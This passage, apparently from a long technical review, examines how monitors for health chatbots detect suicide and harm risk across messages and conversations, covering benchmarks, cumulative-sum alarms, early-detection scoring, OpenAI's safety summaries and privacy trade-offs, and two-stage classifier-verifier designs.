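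A live monitor would probably gain less from conversation history than the group-chat study reports, because the study's segments include messages sent after the suspicious one. In both examples above, a later message clarifies the suspicious one. A monitor that had to decide immediately would not have had the friend's explanation or the remark about life being meaningless.

*Reading Between the Signs* (2025) gives a cleaner estimate of how much earlier messages help, though for a different task: predicting whether adolescents would later express suicidal ideation online. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.65 when the model used only a user's latest interaction. It rose to about 0.72 with around 15 interactions and then levelled off. Half the users had no more than three interactions, so the study had little data on longer histories and does not show that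 15 messages are enough for a health chatbot.

### When history lowers the score

A model can also appear to do worse with context if people labelled the messages without it. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a small Llama model to label emotions in text conversations with Crisis Text Line, an American crisis service. On 493 messages, the model matched the human label 36.9% of the time without context and 30.2% with it. Gong and colleagues say that the human labels were made without context, so the model could be marked wrong for correctly labelling a message as sad when it seemed hopeful on its own.

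They still preferred the version with context because its labels were steadier. The labelled emotion changed between consecutive messages 63.9% of the time with context and 84.2% without it. Steadier labels are not necessarily more accurate, since a model that just repeated the last emotion would be steadier still.

*Calling the Bluff* (2026), a study of harmful chat in general, used a stricter test. The researchers wrote 60 pairs of dialogues that ended with the same message but differed in what came before. In one dialogue of each pair, the speaker was reporting or opposing something harmful, and in the other they were endorsing it or recruiting others. Models that read the full dialogue classified both members correctly in at most two of the 60 pairs (3.3%). They also wrongly flagged 55% to 72% of the harmless dialogues. The researchers assigned the labels themselves and call the test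 exploratory, but it shows that a classifier can make almost no use of the history it receives.

Recent chatbots do much better on a similar test. *DailySafe* (2026) changed one earlier message so that a practical risk either remained or disappeared. For example, a user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and has earlier given the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. Claude Opus 5.5 went along with the user's plan in 3.3% of trials when the risk was present and 73.3% when it was not, compared with 17.2% and 85.0% for GPT-6 Sol. These results suggest that using the conversation history is no longer the main obstacle for large models, although many monitors are far smaller. Health monitors also have to deal with much vaguer evidence than a vehicle's height.

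### How to present the history

Developers also have to decide what form the history should take. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, using eight specially written five-message sequences in which suicide risk increased. Each chatbot received every sequence in three ways. The chatbots recommended suitable real-world help in time in 10 of 24 cases when they saw each message alone, in 12 when the messages arrived in an ordinary conversation, and in 21 when each request contained all the user's messages so far, without the chatbot's replies.

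A monitor can use this last format, even though the chatbot itself has to work within the conversation. But the result does not yet show that monitors should ignore the chatbot's side, because the format also included an instruction to consider all the information, which may explain much of the improvement. The difference between this format and ordinary conversation also varied by product, and there was none for ChatGPT.

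Liu and colleagues also avoided user messages whose meaning depended on a question from the chatbot, though such messages are common in real conversations. If the chatbot asks whether the user has thought about suicide and the user replies "most nights", a monitor that reads only the user's messages will miss the disclosure.

Models designed for counselling transcripts keep both the client's and the counsellor's messages. One network converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and adds a marker for the speaker. A second network processes these lists in order, instead of the original words. It can learn that a question about suicide means something different when a counsellor asks it in a routine check than when a client brings it up.

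This two-level design also helps with long sessions, because each message goes through the first network separately. The older BERT classifiers that Gong and colleagues tested could read at most 512 tokens at a time, which is only a few hundred words. But the first network can lose details when it compresses a message. If a client says "I still have it" in message 30, the second network may not have enough detail left to connect "it" to something in message 4. Such models also often learn from one label for the whole session, which doesn't identify the message that should have raised the flag.

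### The limits of a longer history

MindGuard's training examples had a maximum length of 4,096 tokens, including the instructions. If a user's message and the chatbot's reply total 200 tokens, fewer than 20 exchanges fit. Areias and colleagues later tested a retrained version, combined with a second check, on simulated conversations of up to 50 turns. They found no significant decline in performance between conversations of at most 10 turns, 11 to 18 turns, and 19 or more. This is encouraging for an ordinary session, but people who confide in a chatbot for months can go far beyond 50 turns.

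The simplest way to handle a longer conversation is to keep only the most recent part. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) divided chats from the gaming platform into blocks of 50 lines, partly because language models tend to miss information in the middle of a long text. But a cut-off can remove the message that matters. The request to rehome a cat, for example, would again look routine if the user's remarks about being a burden came 60 messages earlier.

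Reading everything is expensive because the monitor has to do it again at every turn. With 200 tokens per exchange, the total after n exchanges is:

200 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 100 × n × (n + 1)

The monitor must read 11,000 tokens in total for ten exchanges and 255,000 for fifty, so a conversation five times as long costs about 23 times as much to monitor. Developers can reduce the cost by storing the calculations for the earlier text, as long as that text stays the same. This works less well with a moving window, because the beginning of the text changes at every turn. Farinhas and colleagues chose small models partly because they considered reasoning models with 20 to 120 billion parameters too slow and expensive for checking messages in real time.

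A monitor that reads a long history also sees old disclosures. Someone who mentioned a past suicide attempt at the start of a chat may later ask for a recipe, and the monitor has to recognise that the new message is harmless. MindGuard's training labels allow for this, because under the judge's instructions a message can be safe again after an unsafe one if the user calms down, withdraws a threat or looks for help.

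That rule makes sense for labeling a single message, but it would be dangerous for deciding when to end a safety response. A suicidal user may say "forget it, I'm fine" out of shame or fear that someone will call the police. Areias and colleagues separate the two decisions. Their classifier labels each new message, while another part of the system records that the conversation recently involved risk and keeps the safety guidance active over the following turns. The chatbot can then answer the request for a recipe without treating the earlier danger as over.

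## Noticing risk that builds up over many messages and conversations

Someone reviewing a finished chat only has to decide whether it contains risk, but a live monitor also has to notice when the risk begins. By the last message, it may be too late for the chatbot to ask a question or offer a crisis line. A monitor can be good at recognising risky conversations but poor at spotting the turn where they became risky.

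### Finding the turn where risk begins

CRADLE-Dialogue, the set of 600 conversations that GPT-5 wrote from Reddit posts, tests both abilities. Byun and colleagues randomly assigned the crisis to come out in the first three turns for a third of the posts, in turns 4 to 6 for another third, and in turn 7 or later for the rest. The conversations average 15 turns and take place in seven situations, including a therapy session, a visit to the doctor and an online comment thread. In 160 conversations the clinicians found neither an Alert (an ambiguous early sign) nor a Confirm (an explicit crisis), so a model that always predicts a crisis will raise false alarms.

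Each model labeled the conversations in order, one user turn at a time. At each turn, it received the conversation history and its own earlier labels, and had to label only the new message. Byun and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. At the turn level, a label counted as correct only if the model gave it on the right turn. At the conversation level, they pooled all the labels from a conversation and ignored which turns they came from.

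Their main measure was F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the clinicians' labels and most of its own labels are right:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

They report micro F1, which pools the labels for all types of crisis, so common types count for more than rare ones. The table shows scores for six of the models on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is calculated from F1 and sensitivity using the formula.

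| Model | F1, conversation level | F1, turn level | Sensitivity, turn level | Positive predictive value, turn level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.1 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.0 | 48.9 | 56.8 | 43 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned for this task | 68.9 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.4 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 33.0 | 64.6 | 22 |

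Claude scored highest on both measures, but its F1 fell by 13 points when it also had to identify the correct turn. It found about 450 of the clinicians' 713 labels and added about 420 that the clinicians had not given at that turn. The companies have since released stronger versions of all three commercial models, so current scores may be higher.

Exact matching is a harsh test because it counts the right label given one turn late as two errors, a miss on the correct turn and a false label on the next. A label ten turns late gets the same penalty. Even the clinicians sometimes put the same label on different turns. Byun and colleagues conclude that current models aren't reliable enough for real-time crisis intervention, but their scores don't show how late the models were. Areias and colleagues measured the delay of their own system, which first flagged risk an average of 1.90 turns after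 the psychologists did, with a median of 0.

Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. Claude's answers matched the clinicians' exactly on 88.6% of turns, but a program that always answered "none" would have been right on at least 84%, because the 713 labels cover at most 713 of the 4,527 user turns.

### Early signs, premature certainty and the past tense

Alerts were the hardest labels for the models. Of the 237 Alerts, Gemini 3 Flash gave no label to 99 and named a specific crisis for another 58. In one conversation, a user writes, "I'm officially 100 days clean today." The clinicians gave this an Alert for a past crisis because the milestone implies that the user had something to recover from. All six models in the published example answered "none". Missing the milestone may do little harm that day, but the monitor would then have trouble interpreting "I slipped" a week later.

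Models also labelled a crisis before the user had disclosed it. In another example, a user describes old and recent wounds that a girlfriend has bandaged. The clinicians gave the message an Alert because the user had not yet said how the wounds happened. Five of the six models labelled it as ongoing self-harm. That may well be correct, but an Alert gives the chatbot a reason to ask, and a system that doesn't ask will sometimes treat an accident as self-harm. A premature Confirm can also cause a second error, because the models were instructed not to label the same crisis twice. A model that followed this instruction would give no label when the user does disclose what happened.

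In the third example, a user says of an ex-partner, "He was abusing me," and explains that they never reported it and are now stuck because there is no paperwork. The clinicians judged the abuse to be ongoing, but all six models labelled it as past. The case is arguable on these words alone, but people often describe a situation in the past tense while they are still in it. A monitor that labels current abuse as past may not prompt the chatbot to ask whether the user is safe now.

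Some models missed too much and others flagged too much. Qwen2.5-72B found more of the clinicians' labels than any other model, but it also flagged 24.5% of the turns where the clinicians had found nothing. Qwen3-14B gave only 285 false labels but missed 442 true ones. A model's size did not reliably predict either kind of error.

To improve on this, Byun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 3,058 more conversations. Its sensitivity to Alerts rose from 27% to 45% for ongoing crises and from 14% to 31% for past ones. The confusion about time hardly changed, with the model labelling 23% of ongoing domestic violence as past before training and 20% afterwards. GPT-5 wrote both the training and test conversations and placed the labels in the training ones, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5 tends to pace a disclosure.

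### Severe and moderate risk in MHDash

In the MHDash test, a model assigns one risk level to a whole ten-round conversation and does not have to identify where the risk began. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 150 conversations. They fine-tuned two older, smaller classifiers on the MHDash training set and gave the other six, all general language models, only five examples. The results for five of the eight show how misleading overall accuracy can be.

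| Model | Accuracy on risk level | Severe cases found | Moderate cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 68.0% | 0% | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 68.0% | 0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 100% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 100% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.0% | 87.5% | 39.1% |

The two classifiers with the best accuracy missed every severe case. Judging by the percentages, the test had only eight severe conversations, so 87.5% is seven out of eight. That is too few to rank the general models on severe cases, but missing all eight is a clearer failure. Severe cases were also rare in training, and the classifiers probably learned to choose the more common labels.

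The general models' low accuracy may come partly from the labels. More than half the conversations in MHDash are labelled "not related" and only 2.3% are labelled "no risk", and a model could easily confuse the two without endangering anyone. The models' misses among moderate cases are more worrying, because a crisis that develops slowly will usually look moderate before it looks severe, and a model that recognises only the severe stage will react late.

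Zhang and colleagues write that the differences between models grow in multi-turn conversations, where signs of risk emerge gradually, but they published no results for the same models on single messages, so their results can't show this. They also found that models did worst, and least consistently, on conversations about recovery and those in which the user asked directly for help. A model that correctly detected that a user was getting better might have been marked wrong, because the labels came from the original posts. BERT can process only 512 tokens and the average conversation has about 430 words, so the last messages of many conversations may have been cut off.

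### Adding up weak signals

Suppose five messages in a row from a user get risk scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. A monitor that compares each score separately with a threshold of 0.5 will flag none of them, even though the scores have more than doubled.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect this kind of slow rise. The method dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, and engineers and computer scientists still use it for many kinds of alarm. It keeps a running total, S:

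Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + scoreₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

At each turn, the monitor adds the new score and subtracts an allowance, k, for the level of risk that an ordinary message would show. It raises the alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. With k = 0.2 and h = 0.5, the five messages give these totals:

| Turn | Score | Score − k | Running total S | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
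| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | No |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | No |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 | Yes |

The alarm comes at the fifth turn. A lower threshold h would trigger it earlier but cause more false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes this trade-off for the same rule applied to how language models reason.

The maximum in the formula stops the total from falling below zero. Without it, ten harmless questions about recipes, each with a score of 0, would take the total to −2. The five messages with rising scores would then lift it only to −1.3, and the monitor would miss them.

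The effect of a single high score fades if the messages that follow score low. If a user jokes about dying of embarrassment and the message scores 0.6, the total rises to 0.4, and two further messages with a score of 0 bring it back to zero. *CUSP* (2026), which describes a hazard alarm for off-road vehicles, uses the rule partly for this reason. In a health chat, however, this could be dangerous. An explicit statement of suicidal intent with a score of 0.65 would raise the total from zero to only 0.45, and the monitor would not raise an alert unless later messages increased it further. A developer who used the rule would therefore also need an ordinary threshold for single messages.

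A long conversation can also set off the alarm when nothing has got worse. Someone who is grieving might write message after message with a score of 0.25. Each adds 0.05 to the total, so the alarm goes off at the eleventh message. The vehicle alarm in *CUSP* deals with differences between sites by setting its limit from scores measured during a short stretch of normal driving. A chatbot monitor could similarly compare users' messages with their own usual ones. But someone who has been depressed for months would have a high baseline, so the monitor might treat their despair as normal.

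In theory, the rule gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. The standard result assumes independent observations, and each score has to be a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the observation fits the dangerous state than the ordinary one:

score = log(probability of the observation if risk is present ÷ probability if it is absent)

Scores from a guardrail classifier meet neither condition. Each score is the model's confidence in a category, and messages in a conversation depend heavily on each other.

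Adding up message scores can count the same disclosure more than once, especially when the monitor reads the whole history at every turn. If a user mentions suicide in message 3, that disclosure may also raise the scores of messages 4, 5 and 6, and the sum would count it four times. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scores each exchange separately to avoid a similar problem when auditing chatbots' replies, but these scores can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one. MindGuard's labels suggest a compromise, since its classifier reads the history but judges only whether the new message adds a sign of risk. Scores of that kind would be more suitable for adding up.

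*SafeDream* (2026) uses a cumulative sum to detect deliberate attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, but no published monitor for health chatbots appears to use one. The nearest is probably GAUGE, from *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), which averages the risk in a chatbot's replies to track whether they are moving a conversation in a harmful emotional direction. An average is steadier than a single score, but it can hide a change late in a long conversation. If twenty messages with a score of 0 came before the five rising ones, the average of all 25 would be only 0.07.

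Some evidence suggests that signs of risk cluster in real conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in DelusionEval, a collection that keeps the order of the turns. When a reply showed a risk factor, the next reply was more likely than usual to show the same one, and different risk factors tended to appear together. The study treats a single detection as too little evidence of psychological harm and repeated detections as more informative. However, because detections cluster, three in a row are weaker evidence than three independent ones. For example, a detector that misreads a user's favourite figure of speech will probably misread it every time.

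### Scoring a late flag

Researchers who study social media posts have been measuring how late systems are in detecting risk for about ten years. In the eRisk evaluations, a system reads a person's posts in order and tries to decide, as early as possible, whether the person shows signs of a condition such as depression. David Losada and Fabio Crestani proposed the usual measure, the early risk detection error (ERDE), in 2016. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the full definition. Each user adds a penalty that depends on the system's decision and on k, the number of posts it had read when it decided (this k is not the allowance in the cumulative sum).

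| Decision | User at risk | User not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flag after k posts | lcₒ(k) × c_tp | c_fp |
| No flag | c_fn | 0 |

Here c_tp, c_fp and c_fn are fixed costs for a true positive, a false positive and a false negative. The latency cost, lcₒ(k), rises from almost 0 to almost 1 around a deadline of o posts:

lcₒ(k) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o))

A system's ERDE is its average cost per user, so lower is better. In the first eRisk task, the organisers set c_tp and c_fn to 1 and c_fp to about 0.13, the share of test users who were depressed. Because c_tp equals c_fn, a very late flag is penalised as much as no flag. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) explains that this is because late detection can have serious consequences.

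Researchers usually report ERDE with deadlines of 5 and 50 posts. The choice makes an enormous difference, as the cost of a correct flag shows:

| Posts read before the flag | Cost with a deadline of 5 | Cost with a deadline of 50 | Chance of risk that justifies a flag, deadline of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 95% |
| 23 | 1.00 | 0.00 | over 99.9% |

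The last column compares a flag with never flagging the user. After one post, a correct flag avoids nearly the full penalty for a miss, so flagging is worthwhile even if the user is only 12% likely to be at risk. After ten posts, a correct flag reduces the penalty by less than 0.01, while a false alarm still adds 0.13, so a system that minimises ERDE should flag only users who are at least 95% likely to be at risk. This is absurd for a crisis monitor, because a person in danger at the tenth message still needs help.

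The short deadline also rewards hasty decisions. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) observes that good ERDE scores require thresholds tuned for early predictions, as well as a good model. But five posts may contain very little evidence. *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (2023) gives "This week was hard for me" as an example of a post that is too vague to link to depression. In the same study, a system correctly flagged one user at post 23, which the researchers considered reasonable. The penalty for that flag is almost zero with a deadline of 30 and almost the maximum with a deadline of 5.

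Researchers have proposed several alternatives. The 2018 study suggested a version of ERDE based on the percentage of a user's posts that the system has read, which is fairer when some people post far more than others. A live monitor couldn't use it during a chat, since nobody knows how long the conversation will be, but an auditor could apply it afterwards. Latency-weighted F1 reduces the ordinary F1 score according to the median delay of the correct flags. *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) also reports this measure. ERDE is still in use, and *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) builds a modified form of it into training so that the model learns to avoid late decisions as well as wrong ones.

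The bigger problem with using ERDE for chatbots is that it measures delay from the user's first post, on the assumption that the person was at risk all along. Someone may send a chatbot 40 messages about recipes and emails before showing any sign of distress. With a deadline of 5 messages, a monitor that flagged message 41 immediately would get the maximum penalty. Researchers could instead measure delay from the first sign of risk that clinicians noticed. CRADLE-Dialogue's Alerts would make this possible for the 203 conversations with both an Alert and a Confirm, and a flag between the two would be early in a way that matters to the user.

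### Remembering risk from one conversation to the next

A monitor that reads only the current conversation misses signs of risk in earlier ones. Someone might hint at suicide on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask a question that looks routine without Monday's context. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in ChatGPT in May 2026 for such cases.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short notes about facts from earlier chats that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then try to calm the situation, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest something safer. The notes are separate from the memory used to personalise its answers. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

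Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much of the earlier context might be relevant and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the resulting rules. The company says it keeps the summaries "only for a limited time", which could mean days or months.

OpenAI tested the updates on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reports these improvements:

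| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The numbers are encouraging but hard to interpret without the starting points. If they are relative increases, 50% could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of context at the same time, so the figures for several conversations don't isolate the effect of the summaries.

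In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors are more serious than lapses in relevance. If a novelist asks for help with a suicidal character and the summary attributes the character's thoughts to the novelist, later chats may start from a false belief about them. OpenAI doesn't report how often summaries contain such mistakes, or how many people have a summary despite never being at risk. It found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries in everyday chats.

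An assistant that remembers a user's past crisis may still respond badly to it. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that remembers its users over 60 sessions. They built 1,584 simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 real people, varying how the users talked and how much they knew about health. In the first kind of run, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal ideation, self-harm or anxiety, and never mentioned it again. In the second, the user came back to the crisis and was recovering, stuck, torn between hope and hopelessness, or apparently better but still distressed. The third kind was a control with no added crisis. Combining the three types of crisis with the three kinds of run gave 14,256 simulations.

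After a crisis, the assistant's advice suited the user's stage of recovery less well than in matching parts of the control runs. Its main fault was giving recommendations before the user was ready, which was most common when recovery had stalled. When users brought the crisis up again, premature advice became less frequent, but advice that lagged behind their progress did not. The assistant left out things that clinicians expected, such as following up or planning the next step, more often than it gave plainly unproductive advice, which was rare.

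Min and colleagues tested one assistant model, Gemma 4 31B, and used a much smaller model to play the users, so their results may not apply to ChatGPT. But they point to a gap in OpenAI's evaluation, which measured safe responses in high-risk situations. A reminder that a user was suicidal last month could help ChatGPT refuse a dangerous request today without helping it decide whether to ask about last month.

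### The privacy objection

People often tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they expect nobody else to find out. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide for companies and others working on the problem, accepts that preventing suicide often requires sharing information, but warns that current AI systems lack consent mechanisms for sensitive health data and protections equivalent to HIPAA, the US law on health record privacy. A chatbot company's notes about a suicidal person may therefore lack the legal protection that a therapist's notes have.

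OpenAI's stated limits partly address this objection. A short note that the company deletes after a while exposes less than a permanent record of every conversation, and the restriction to serious safety concerns should keep the note out of ordinary chats. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, turning memory off does not stop the company from using earlier context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. The page explains how to review, correct and delete ordinary memories but mentions no such controls for safety summaries, so users may have no way of finding out if their summary is wrong.

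The same exception applies to temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history and which some people presumably choose for their most private questions. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that these chats can also draw on safety-relevant information from earlier conversations, and that OpenAI can keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons. The company hasn't said whether it keeps summaries for as long.

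A reasonable argument for not offering an opt-out is that someone who is planning suicide and doesn't want anyone to interfere would be especially likely to use it. But people who know they can't switch the system off may say less, leaving fewer warning signs to summarise. OpenAI hasn't published evidence on how often this happens. Critics quoted by Futurism had already attacked the company's scanning of chats as surveillance before it introduced the summaries.

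OpenAI offers some business customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Its safety systems for these customers could therefore check only one interaction at a time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* announced a preview of Private Safety Processing, which is supposed to strengthen safeguards across interactions while maintaining zero data retention. The company had not yet published the technical details. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the scheme is for eligible business and developer accounts and doesn't cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT. A company that builds a health app on OpenAI's models might therefore qualify.

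## Checking a flag a second time before acting on it

A monitor that catches vague, early signs of danger will also flag many people who are only tired, joking or sad. Several developers therefore use two models in sequence. A small, fast classifier reads every message and flags anything that might be risky. A slower language model, the verifier, then reads only the flagged messages and confirms or rejects each flag.

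For self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers, set to miss as little as possible, to pick out relevant content, which a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Ash's monitor also uses a language model to verify flags from a faster first model.

The main reason to use a reasoning model only for the second check is that it needs a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. Medicine has long used the same approach. As *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains, HIV programmes typically start with a highly sensitive test and give a highly specific one only to people who test positive, so the specific test can be more expensive.

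### The arithmetic of two stages

In a two-stage system, a message leads to action only if both models flag it:

sensitivity of the pair = classifier's sensitivity × share of risky flagged messages that the verifier confirms

false positive rate of the pair = classifier's false positive rate × share of harmless flagged messages that the verifier confirms

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are risky. The classifier flags 95% of the risky messages and 10% of the harmless ones. The verifier then confirms 95% of the flagged risky messages and 20% of the flagged harmless ones.

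| | Risky messages | Harmless messages | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 9,900 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| Confirmed by the verifier | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The verifier checks only 1,085 messages and removes four fifths of the false alarms, but it also dismisses five real cases, in addition to the five that the classifier missed. It can't recover those earlier misses because it checks only flagged messages, so the classifier has to flag even doubtful ones.

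Developers need to measure the verifier's error rates on messages the classifier has already flagged. A harmless message that the classifier flagged probably looks dangerous, so the verifier may well flag it too. In the example, the verifier might wrongly flag 2% of all harmless messages but 20% of those the classifier had already flagged. A developer who multiplied the classifier's 10% false positive rate by 2% would expect a combined rate of 0.2%, but the actual rate would be 2%.

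### When either system may raise the alarm

Two systems can also work in parallel, each reading everything, with a flag from either one being enough. A risky case then goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the chances of a miss multiply:

miss rate of the pair = miss rate of system A × miss rate of system B

Ash works partly like this, because the chatbot can offer crisis resources when the monitor has missed the risk.

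Both calculations are wrong when the systems make the same mistakes. The table shows two monitors that each miss 10% of risky cases and flag 5% of harmless ones, first when their errors are independent and then when they have half their errors in common.

| Design | Errors | Risky cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | | 10% | 5% |
| Either may flag | Independent | 1% | 9.75% |
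| Either may flag | Half shared | 5% | 7.5% |
| Both must flag | Independent | 19% | 0.25% |
| Both must flag | Half shared | 15% | 2.5% |

When the two checks share errors, the parallel design misses five times as many people as simple multiplication predicts, and the two-stage design raises ten times as many false alarms as predicted. As a small compensation, the two-stage design misses fewer people than predicted, because the verifier tends to recognise the same cases as the classifier.

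Medical researchers correct for this by adding a covariance, which measures how far two tests tend to be right or wrong on the same cases. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the formula for tests in series:

sensitivity of the pair = sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B + covariance

In the example, this is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.85, so the pair misses 15%.

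### How far models share their errors

Large language models share many errors, even when different companies built them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. This suggests that a small classifier and a large verifier might complement each other.

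A test closer to the two-stage design was less encouraging. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two fast classifier-like models with ordinary LLM judges at grading essays, exam answers and chatbot replies. The LLM judges repeated 96.0% of one fast model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's, where independent errors would have given about half. Passing the uncertain cases to an LLM raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. It did save money, since the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the fast models.

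Neither study tested crisis detection, but in *aipsy-judge* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 labeled chat turns for signs of a crisis. All three agreed on 93% of 3,000 items. When they differed from a psychologist, they over-flagged more often than they under-flagged. If they over-flag the same messages, a verifier from a different company won't remove many false alarms.

Adding a second model doesn't automatically reduce misses. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, tested a traditional classifier and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 2,000 social media posts labelled as suicidal ideation. The classifier missed 40 and the language model missed 181. If a flag from either model had been enough, and their errors were independent, the two together would have missed about four. A weighted combination missed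 37, which was not a significant improvement on the classifier alone. But this wasn't a fair test of accepting a flag from either model, because the weights favoured the classifier and a flag from the language model alone often wasn't enough.

A weak verifier can discard many true cases. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) ran a word list over text that teenagers had typed on their own phones. In one group it flagged 8,247 entries, and staff judged 53% of them to be related to suicide. Only about 14.5% of those related entries sincerely expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while about 20% were jokes or exaggeration. A second check was worth trying, but GPT-4o mini, now an old model, kept only 65% of the true cases among the flagged entries, so even with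 a perfect word list, the two steps together would have missed about a third of true cases.

The verifier can also be a person. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, a small classifier flags messages in a peer-support chat and moderators verify the flags. A moderator is probably less likely than a second model to repeat the classifier's mistakes, but a moderator can't check a flag before every chatbot reply.

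### Sword Health's three components

The Sword Health study by Areias and colleagues is the fullest published test of a two-stage monitor for mental-health chats. Their classifier is a retrained version of MindGuard's 4-billion-parameter model and uses the same three categories. Its flags affect the chat only after the verifier, GPT-5-chat, confirms them.

The verifier follows a written policy. It confirms a flag when there are signs of present or future self-harm, or of ongoing abuse, neglect or threats towards others. It rejects flags raised by figures of speech, academic discussion, or reflection on the past with no sign of current danger. A past suicide attempt alone is not enough to confirm or dismiss a flag. Ambiguous remarks, including passive suicidal thoughts, call for a clarifying question first.

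Once a flag is confirmed, the system adds clinical instructions to the chatbot's prompt before the chatbot replies. For self-harm, the chatbot should acknowledge what the user said without minimising it, express concern openly and continue the conversation. If the danger seems imminent, it should also encourage the user to contact a crisis service. For possible harm to others, it should ask about current risk without interrogating the user about names, places or times. The chatbot still writes its own reply, so the user doesn't suddenly get a fixed crisis message.

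To test the system, Areias and colleagues built 200 patient profiles from CRADLE Bench's Reddit posts, divided among safe, self-harm and harm-to-others scenarios. For harm to others, they rewrote the posts from the viewpoint of the person intending harm. A language model played each patient in conversations with GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Five psychologists rated the 662 conversations (9,348 turns in total) without knowing whether the safety system was on.

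### How well the system detected risk

The researchers measured detection on the 400 conversations with the safety system on. Sensitivity was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95) and specificity was 0.85 (0.78 to 0.91). The system never wrongly labelled a conversation as self-harm, so all its false alarms were for harm to others. That category is difficult partly because a threat can be too vague to act on.

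The results hardly changed with the length of the conversation:

| Length | Conversations | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 turns | 109 | 0.91 (0.82 to 0.97) | 0.85 (0.69 to 0.94) |
| 11 to 18 turns | 244 | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.95) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| 19 turns or more | 47 | 0.93 (0.77 to 1.00) | 0.83 (0.57 to 0.95) |

The group of longest conversations is too small to rule out a substantial decline. Areias and colleagues also left out every conversation that didn't end naturally, so the test doesn't cover people who leave in the middle of a disclosure.

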